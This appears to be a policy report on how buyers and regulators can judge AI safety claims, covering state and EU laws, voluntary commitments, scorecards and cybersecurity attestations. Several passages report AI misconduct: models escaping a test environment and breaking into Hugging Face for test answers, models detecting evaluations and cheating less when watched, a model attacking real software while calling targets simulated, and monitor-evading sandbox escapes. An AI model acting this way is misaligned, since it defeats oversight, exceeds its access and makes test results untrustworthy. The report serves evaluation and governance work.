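| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents, plus registration every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
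| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York, but with yearly registration and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; the Commission can fine since August 2026 |

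The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must each write a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

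None of the three laws sets an acceptable level of risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and must then do what it said, so two developers with very different standards can both comply. ISO 14001 has the same weakness. The Illinois audit will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, not whether its model is safe. But the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so any buyer will be able to read them.

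The laws also offer some protection against safetywashing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But only the state's attorney general can sue, and the fines are small: $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the revenue threshold. New York had planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, but cut them by 90% in an amendment that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* summarises. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

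Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with $10 billion in turnover could be fined $300 million, a hundred times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. The EU's strictest duties also start at a lower threshold, since the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act still applies to Meta. The code covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the resulting documents go to the Commission, though the Act also entitles companies that build products on a general-purpose model to information about its capabilities and limits.

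### Washington's voluntary approach

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on developers' cooperation. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order carries no penalties and cannot be used to create a licensing requirement. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, but the White House postponed the signing over worries about competitiveness.

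According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House said it had finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A proposal for reforming the order, included in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), argues that secrecy weakens developers' reasons to take part. Developers can't examine the tests or check that the agency treats every company alike. Buyers get even less information, since the order provides for sharing results with developers and researchers but does not mention customers.

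Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but points out that it builds significant institutions, which a later government could make compulsory. Within days, the government used something close to compulsion. On June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in time, so it shut both models down for everyone, as Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) recounts. Almost 20 days later the department lifted the controls in return for several commitments, including access to future frontier models before release. The order had made such access voluntary, but Anthropic agreed to it under pressure. Other developers made no such commitments. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls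 if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it did not define criteria for doing so.

### Accidents and investors

The Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people, and Congress passed the right-to-know law less than two years later. AI has had no accident on that scale. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to do this. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. CBS News reported that Anthropic had disclosed four hacking incidents of its own by September.

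Five senators responded within two weeks by writing to the administration. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Congress had passed neither by early December. The Illinois law can't be a response to the Hugging Face break-in, because legislators passed it in May, before the break-in.

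These accidents did far less harm than the environmental disasters, but they probably make a purchase requirement more likely. Bhopal's victims were not Union Carbide's customers, so a company buying pesticide had little reason to fear for itself, whereas a company that buys AI can easily imagine being harmed as Hugging Face was.

Investor pressure has been weaker for AI safety than it was for the environment. Shareholders in oil and chemical companies could put resolutions to a vote, but for most of 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had public shareholders. That may change with Anthropic's first public share sale. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Listed companies must keep disclosing such risks, and shareholders can sue if the disclosures mislead them.

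Investors may not want stricter rules, though. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) connects a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares to November's midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. If that reading is right, shareholders saw regulation mainly as a cost. For now, investor pressure makes a baseline less likely for AI safety than it was for environmental reporting.

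### A few companies in a fast-changing field

The EU's sustainability directive originally covered more than 50,000 companies. By contrast, a White House accord reached at the end of September 2026 covers six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI). They promised internal controls, independent audits and board-level oversight. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Duball quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling it "a start".

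Because there are so few frontier developers, officials can deal with each one directly, and thousands of buyers can rely on the same evidence. This makes a common standard more likely than it was in environmental reporting, but harder to enforce through purchasing. A carmaker that dropped a polluting parts supplier could usually find another, but a buyer that excludes two frontier developers has few others to choose from.

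Environmental reporting also had time to settle, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every report. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Illinois's audits begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If the trend continues, agents will by then handle tasks

2^(18/7) ≈ 5.9

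times as long. The computing threshold may age too, if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less training. Rapid change has helped to get laws passed, with three states acting in under ten months, but it makes a lasting baseline less likely. Buyers have an advantage here because they can revise a tender every year.

### Measurement and politics

The largest difference between the two cases is that AI risks are harder to measure than emissions, which makes a meaningful baseline for AI safety less likely. Researchers could calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burned. Many AI risks have not yet caused harm, so there is no accident rate to work from, and Saeri and colleagues ranked them using the judgement of 272 experts.

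When a model's behaviour is hard to measure, officials may inspect something easier to read, such as its system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that tell it how to behave. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, note that both the EU code and Trump's order on "woke AI" treat such instructions as something regulators can use. They reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about whether system prompts reliably control models. Some studies found that explicit instructions reduced unsafe answers, while others found that models stayed unsafe despite them. Reading a reassuring prompt could therefore give an official what the paper calls a "false sense of control".

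Developers can produce frameworks and prompts on request, so a baseline made up of documents is quite likely. Agreeing on a baseline for how models behave will be much harder.

Political opposition has also come earlier. Climate disclosure spread for decades before governments began withdrawing requirements, whereas the backlash against AI laws started before most of them took effect. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. A month earlier, the European Commission had proposed delaying the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the main deadlines for frontier models.

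Congress might replace the state laws, not just remove them. Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describe a draft House bill from June that would require large developers to disclose information about their models and undergo outside audits. It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The Senate draft would override state laws too. Trump opposes federal legislation and could veto a bill from the new Congress.

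On the other hand, AI safety divides the parties less than climate does. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and the draft House bill has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. When he signed SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A legal baseline for AI safety is less politically secure than the early environmental laws were, but support from both parties gives it a reasonable chance of surviving in some form.

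### Will the law make buyers' requirements redundant?

Regulation could make some of AI buyers' questions unnecessary. A company buying a new van does not need to ask whether it meets exhaust limits, because dealers may not sell new vans that exceed them. If an AI developer must already publish a framework, report incidents and pass an audit, customers' questionnaires may add paperwork without making the model safer. Law is also better suited than procurement to risks that fall on outsiders, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, since buyers have little financial reason to pay for protection against them.

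The comparison with vans fails because exhaust rules limit what a manufacturer may sell, while the state AI laws mostly require developers to write and follow their own plans. A buyer who knows that a vendor complies with SB 53 still doesn't know whether the product is safe enough for the job. The laws also barely cover reliability or bias in ordinary use.

The other view is that buyers will extend the law's standards to companies and places it does not cover. A hospital in Texas can ask for the same framework and audit summary that Illinois requires. A buyer can ask similar questions of a developer with $100 million in revenue, or of a firm that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model. A state might keep such conditions for its own purchases if Congress overrode its law, because American courts often treat a government's purchases differently from its regulations.

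Buyers may also need information that the law does not entitle them to. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed exempts incident reports from freedom of information requests, and the state would publish only combined, anonymous data, starting in 2029. Spencer Fane points out that neither Executive Order 14409 nor the Commerce Department's deal with Anthropic requires anyone to notify customers, and concludes that contracts must require it.

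The second view fits the current laws better, though it would require a lot from buyers, who so far rarely mention loss of control. The approach may also fail with small suppliers that can't afford an audit. Europe has already given smaller companies the right to refuse to answer some of their customers' sustainability questions, and could do the same for AI.

A buyer that copies the law's wording will also copy its gaps. The Illinois bill counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. Without such injury, it counts only if there is harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A contract that used this definition might not require a vendor to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

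## How much do AI safety claims tell a buyer today?

Officials in American cities and counties often learn about an AI product from a form called the AI FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, which formed in 2023 and has more than 600 public bodies as members, wrote the form's 23 open questions on topics such as the product's purpose, training data and performance. Vendors who want to join the coalition must fill in the form, and officials can search many of the completed forms in a public registry.

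### What vendors write on the form

*Disclosure or Marketing?*, by Kuehnert, Johnson, Dotan and Heidari, comes closest to directly testing how much a buyer can learn from such forms. The researchers collected 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored each form on a three-point scale, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), and discussed any disagreements until they settled on a score.

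Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 forms contained no results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy.

The numbers that vendors did give were hard to use. One vendor reported 90% accuracy in internal testing but did not describe the test. Another said its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%, which is useful for a buyer to know but is not evidence that the reports are correct. No vendor had tested its product on a public dataset, so an agency could not compare two products on the same questions.

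These vendors had chosen to join a coalition concerned with AI governance, so other vendors' forms may well be worse. The scores also measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether what they disclosed was true. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete.

In the interviews, vendors gave several reasons for withholding information. Many expected competitors to obtain their answers through public records laws, and small firms without legal staff worried about this most. One vendor said of its methods, "that's our edge". Others had built their product on a large developer's model and could not answer fully because they did not know what data the developer had used. Vendors also saw the form as an advertisement, since customers might first see the product in the registry. Some officials read it that way too, and told the researchers that they cared whether the product solved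 their problem, not how it worked.

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the forms are still useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "mandatory human review," the official knows to ask who reviews what. One official recalled a vendor that answered imperfectly but frankly because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it.

This is plausible, but it is based on a small number of interviews, and the study did not follow purchases to see whether the conversations produced better information. The conversations also help less in a competitive tender, where an official has to treat six bidders alike and can't build a relationship with each. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, and suggest that agencies add pilots, tests or independent audits.

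### Do developers keep their promises?

A vendor that builds on someone else's model can often offer a buyer only the developer's own claims about that model's safety. Many of these claims are public commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against eight commitments the White House secured in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if, by the end of 2024, it had published evidence of doing what the indicator described.

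The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights from theft. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But like Wang and colleagues, a buyer reading public documents cannot tell a company that kept a promise quietly from one that ignored it.

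In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the research group SaferAI graded the other 12 companies' frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice already in use on every point would score 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

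These scores are much lower than those for the White House commitments because Stelling and colleagues assessed how good the companies' promises were, while Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had done what they promised. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them.

Developers can withdraw promises too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approached certain red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. That is defensible, since one company's pause may achieve little if the others continue, but customers can no longer use the policy to predict what the company will do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*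 (2026) interprets the finding as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable replacement.

### Do the scorecards agree?

Two scorecards cover most of the large developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes its index twice a year. Seven experts grade nine companies on six subjects, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The July 2026 edition gave no company more than a C+. Companies did worst on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very capable AI under control. According to the index's text, no company got above a C- on that subject, but its table shows no grade above a D+.

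Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the second scorecard, which measures how much developers disclose. It awards a point for each of 100 items of information, such as a model's size or the source of its training data. The December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gave 13 companies an average of 41 points, 17 fewer than the year before. The researchers had made several indicators stricter, so the fall overstates how much companies' conduct changed. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a related shift among developers from publishing information towards sharing it privately.

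Eight companies appear in both indices. The transparency totals below come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Stanford scorecard.

| Company | Safety score, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Safety rank | Transparency score, December 2025 (maximum 100) | Transparency rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 46 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 35 | 3 |
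| Google | 2.01 | 3 | 41 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 31 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 5 | 26 | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 32 | 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 18 | 7 |

A rank correlation shows how similar the two orders are. For each company, take the difference between its two ranks and square it. The squares add up to 18, and for eight companies the correlation is

1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 0.79

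That looks better than the average of 0.54 between ESG raters, but it is based on only eight companies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1, so the true agreement could be weak or almost perfect.

Most of the agreement between the two scorecards comes from the easy step of placing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of the other five companies. Among those five, the correlation between the scorecards is only 0.2. A buyer choosing between DeepSeek and xAI would get opposite advice from the two scorecards.

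The scorecards also overlap in subject, since 10 of the safety index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, and this should make their rankings more similar. Yet on information sharing itself, the safety index gave xAI a slightly better grade than DeepSeek, while the transparency index gave DeepSeek more than twice xAI's points. The scorecards are seven months apart, so some of the difference could reflect real change.

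The results are less consistent when the other studies are included. IBM came first in the transparency index with 95 points, but it was not among the six companies that did best on the White House commitments, and it scored zero on protecting model weights. Meta was among those six but came in the bottom half for transparency. Both results could be right, because publishing a lot about a model, keeping a particular set of promises and having a good safety plan are different achievements.

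A buyer who turned one of these scorecards into a baseline requirement would also depend on very small differences. A tender that required a C+ in the safety index would have admitted only Anthropic. OpenAI missed the 2.3 cut-off by 0.02 points. If all seven experts graded every subject and the subjects counted equally, raising three of their 42 grades by one step would have been enough for OpenAI to qualify.

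The overall grade can also mislead a buyer with a particular use in mind. Meta came fourth overall but got a D- for current harms, while Alibaba and the Chinese developer Z.ai got a C- despite lower overall scores. A city choosing a public chatbot might care more about the current-harms grade than about plans for superintelligence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades do not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July.

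### Benchmarks that measured capability

Buyers could assess the model rather than the company by asking how it scored on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. But *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that many of these benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was.

The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" took dozens of language models and combined each one's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. It then checked how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark followed the ranking by capability. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety benchmark. The rank correlation is 0.9, so a buyer learns almost nothing from the benchmark that they couldn't have guessed from capability alone.

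Benchmarks of truthfulness and moral knowledge followed much the same pattern. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no work on safety, and report progress on safety. The progress would be partly real, because a model that knows more makes fewer mistakes, and reliability is part of what a buyer means by safety. But the buyer is already paying for capability, and can't tell from such a score whether the vendor did anything more.

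Scores on other benchmarks did not rise with capability. Models that knew more were not consistently better at resisting users who tried to trick them into harmful answers, and more capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. A buyer can account for the effect of capability on safety scores by comparing a model with others of similar capability instead of with the vendor's previous model.

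Since then, researchers have found safety properties that get worse as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One is that models write out their reasoning before acting, so an overseer can read it. The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about six minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes.

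A general claim that a new model is "our safest yet" could be true of its answers to factual questions but false of how easily people can supervise it.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but AI models have developed a similar ability without anyone setting out to build it. The Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026), citing AISI's December post, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research that found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

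The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved differently in those runs. It does show how much a test result could mislead in the worst case. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction f of ordinary tasks, and in a fraction r of tests it recognises the test and behaves perfectly. The tester will then see a failure rate of

(1 − r) × f

If r is 96% and f is 10%, the tester sees a failure rate of 0.4%, or one failure in 250 runs. A buyer would reasonably conclude from this that the product is safe.

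It is less clear how much behaviour changes, and studies so far disagree. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%).

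Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest on the researcher's wider benchmark, cheating in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flaw it could exploit. The researcher, peralice, concluded that it lied and exploited weak graders about as often as the other model, and had mainly improved at avoiding obvious traps. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the finding holds up, a buyer comparing the two models' benchmark scores would have thought one cheated a third as often as the other, when they were about equally honest.

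Hsu and Arnesen (2026), two OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a great deal. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

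This may partly explain the Fable result, since the line that peralice added told the model both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models behave better in use than in tests, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison because they lack the records of real use. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that every model that recognises a test will behave better in it. A buyer who doesn't know whether a test overstates or understates how well a model behaves can't correct for the error.

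Developers could help by reporting how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been without it. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a figure that makes its own tests look less reliable, but a customer still can't tell from it how far off the results are.

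A buyer can still learn a good deal from a failed test. In July 2026 another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during one of AISI's hacking exercises. In its written reasoning, it often claimed that the targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model's arguments for this were invalid, and that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

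A vendor that dismisses a bad test result because the model "knew it was a test" is making a weak excuse. A model's ability to recognize the test is a much stronger reason to doubt a good result, because the model can pass by behaving well only when it detects signs of a test.

One fallback is to monitor the model while it works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one AI system reviews another's actions and written reasoning and can stop it before it does harm. The institute tested this by asking models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

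That 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed in about

36% × 45% = 16%

of them. The institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The experiment measured what the model could do when asked, not what it tends to do unasked. Monitoring is still worth having, but a buyer should not treat a vendor's promise to monitor its agents as a full substitute for tests that the agents can recognise.

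### What a buyer can test now

Some safety claims are still useful because they concern properties defined well enough to test. Resistance to specified kinds of misuse is probably the best example. The tester picks a harmful request, such as help with a particular class of weapon, and tries to get the model to answer it. The model either gives usable help or doesn't, so two competent testers should mostly agree on the result.

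Whether a model can recognise a test also matters less here. A skilled tester types what a real attacker would type, so a model that refuses the tester must also refuse the attacker, unless something else in the test reveals that it is a test. Developers also add separate filters that block dangerous requests whoever sends them.

UK AISI has shown that such tests can detect improvement. Its staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, and record how long the search takes. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The figure comes from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research covering more than 30 frontier systems.

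A buyer could use such a result with little change, by asking how long a named team needed to break the version on offer, and for which kinds of request. However, the testers did eventually get through, and a determined criminal could spend more than seven hours trying. A more skilled team would need less time, so two vendors' figures are comparable only if the same people tested both. An excellent result for biological weapons is also little evidence of protection against fraud, because developers tend to concentrate their defences on the gravest risks.

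Ordinary reliability is also measurable, provided that the failures are common enough to find. Suppose a city asks a housing chatbot 300 questions, picked at random from those its residents have really asked, and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99^300 = 4.9%

The city can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. It would need about three million questions to rule out, with the same confidence, a failure that happens once in a million conversations. Using residents' own questions also makes it harder for the chatbot to distinguish the test from normal use.

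Loss of control is the hardest of the five kinds of safety for a buyer to assess, because failures are rare and the model may detect that it is being tested. For now, a vendor's claim that its agent will stay within its instructions deserves much less weight than its figures for accuracy or for resistance to a specific kind of misuse. A buyer can still limit the damage, without relying on that claim, by restricting which systems the agent can access.

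## What happened when governments required cybersecurity attestations?

Cybersecurity is a closer precedent for AI safety than environmental reporting, because the US government set cybersecurity requirements mainly through purchasing and, as with AI, had trouble inspecting suppliers' systems. Officials at first accepted suppliers' word that they were secure. The Pentagon later decided to require outside assessors, but suspended that requirement in July 2026, four months before it was due to take effect.

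### A checklist with no inspector

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them keep sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, on their own computers. Since 2016, defence contracts have required these companies to follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements. Most of the requirements are concrete, such as using multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Companies promised to meet the requirements by signing the contract, and the Pentagon rarely checked whether they did.

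The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found deficiencies at all nine contractors it assessed, including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and unfixed known vulnerabilities. Contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding a contract, and did not always know which contractors held sensitive information. The auditors did not draw a statistical sample, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole industry, but it was enough to discredit the signed attestations.

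From late 2020, the Pentagon asked contractors to score their own cybersecurity. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the requirement matters. The lowest possible score is −203. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), which examined universities and research contractors, warned that weaknesses like those it had found could go undetected because contractors scored themselves and the new rule did not cover existing contracts.

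Eric Rockwell, who runs an assessment firm, says that "everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score" (Alspach 2026, *CMMC*). He profits from outside assessment and is surely exaggerating, but some contractors did report badly wrong scores.

### What a false score can cost

Contractors that misreport these scores can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Prosecutors must show that the company knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth, but they do not have to prove that it set out to cheat. An employee who brings the case normally receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers.

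Suppose a contractor sends 12 monthly invoices totaling $1 million while falsely attesting to its security. If a court decides that the government would have paid nothing had it known, the contractor owes three times that amount, $3 million, plus a penalty of up to about $28,000 per invoice, for a total of up to about $3.3 million. But because the government did receive the goods, the court might instead value the missing security at a tenth of the price, which would reduce the total to about $0.6 million. Parties usually settle before a court decides.

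MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, settled for $4.6 million in March 2025. According to the Justice Department, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its consultant told it that the true score was −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. MORSECORP admitted these facts. The whistleblower received $851,000.

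The other case is less clear-cut. In 2025, Georgia Tech's research arm agreed to pay $875,000 to settle government allegations that a laboratory had gone without antivirus software and that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. The university said that no data had leaked, and the settlement included no finding of liability. CMMC Compliance Guide's *Cyber AB Town Hall Breakdown* discusses the case as a warning to contractors.

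In both cases, insiders alerted the government. In the earlier compliance model, the Act substantially raises the penalty F but raises the chance of detection p only where an employee knows the truth and is willing to report it. At a small firm with one person in charge of IT, the only potential whistleblower may be the person who filled in the score.

### Outside assessment

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to verify that contractors met requirements they had already accepted. Companies complained about its cost and complexity, and the Pentagon simplified it before issuing a final rule in 2024. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels:

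| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Assessor under the 2024 rule | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract details not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an outside firm, every three years | Self-assessment only |
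| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | 134 | A government team, every three years | Start suspended, though officials still carry out selected assessments |

Outside firms must pass an assessment by the government's own team before they can certify contractors. Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply, so the False Claims Act applies between assessments too.

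Self-assessment under CMMC began on November 10, 2025, and outside assessment was to follow a year later. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended that second phase. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced a 60-day review and said contractors must still protect federal data. Officials told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*.

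In September the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the review supported the pause (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026)). By late October the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)).

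### Was it too expensive?

The Pentagon's main reason was the burden on small businesses, which make up about three quarters of its suppliers. The Small Business Administration, the federal agency that represents them, estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and $388,600 if it is allowed to assess itself (SBA (2026)). The Pentagon's estimates were far lower, from $4,042 to $117,768, because they covered only the assessment.

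A certificate lasts three years, so $593,800 works out to about $198,000 a year. That is almost 10% of revenue for a firm with $2 million in annual defence sales. A firm with $200 million could spend five times as much and use only 0.5% of its revenue. Small firms therefore had good reason to object. *CMMC 2.0 for Small Businesses* (Host, 2026) describes one that was frustrated by fees, paperwork and long waits for an assessor.

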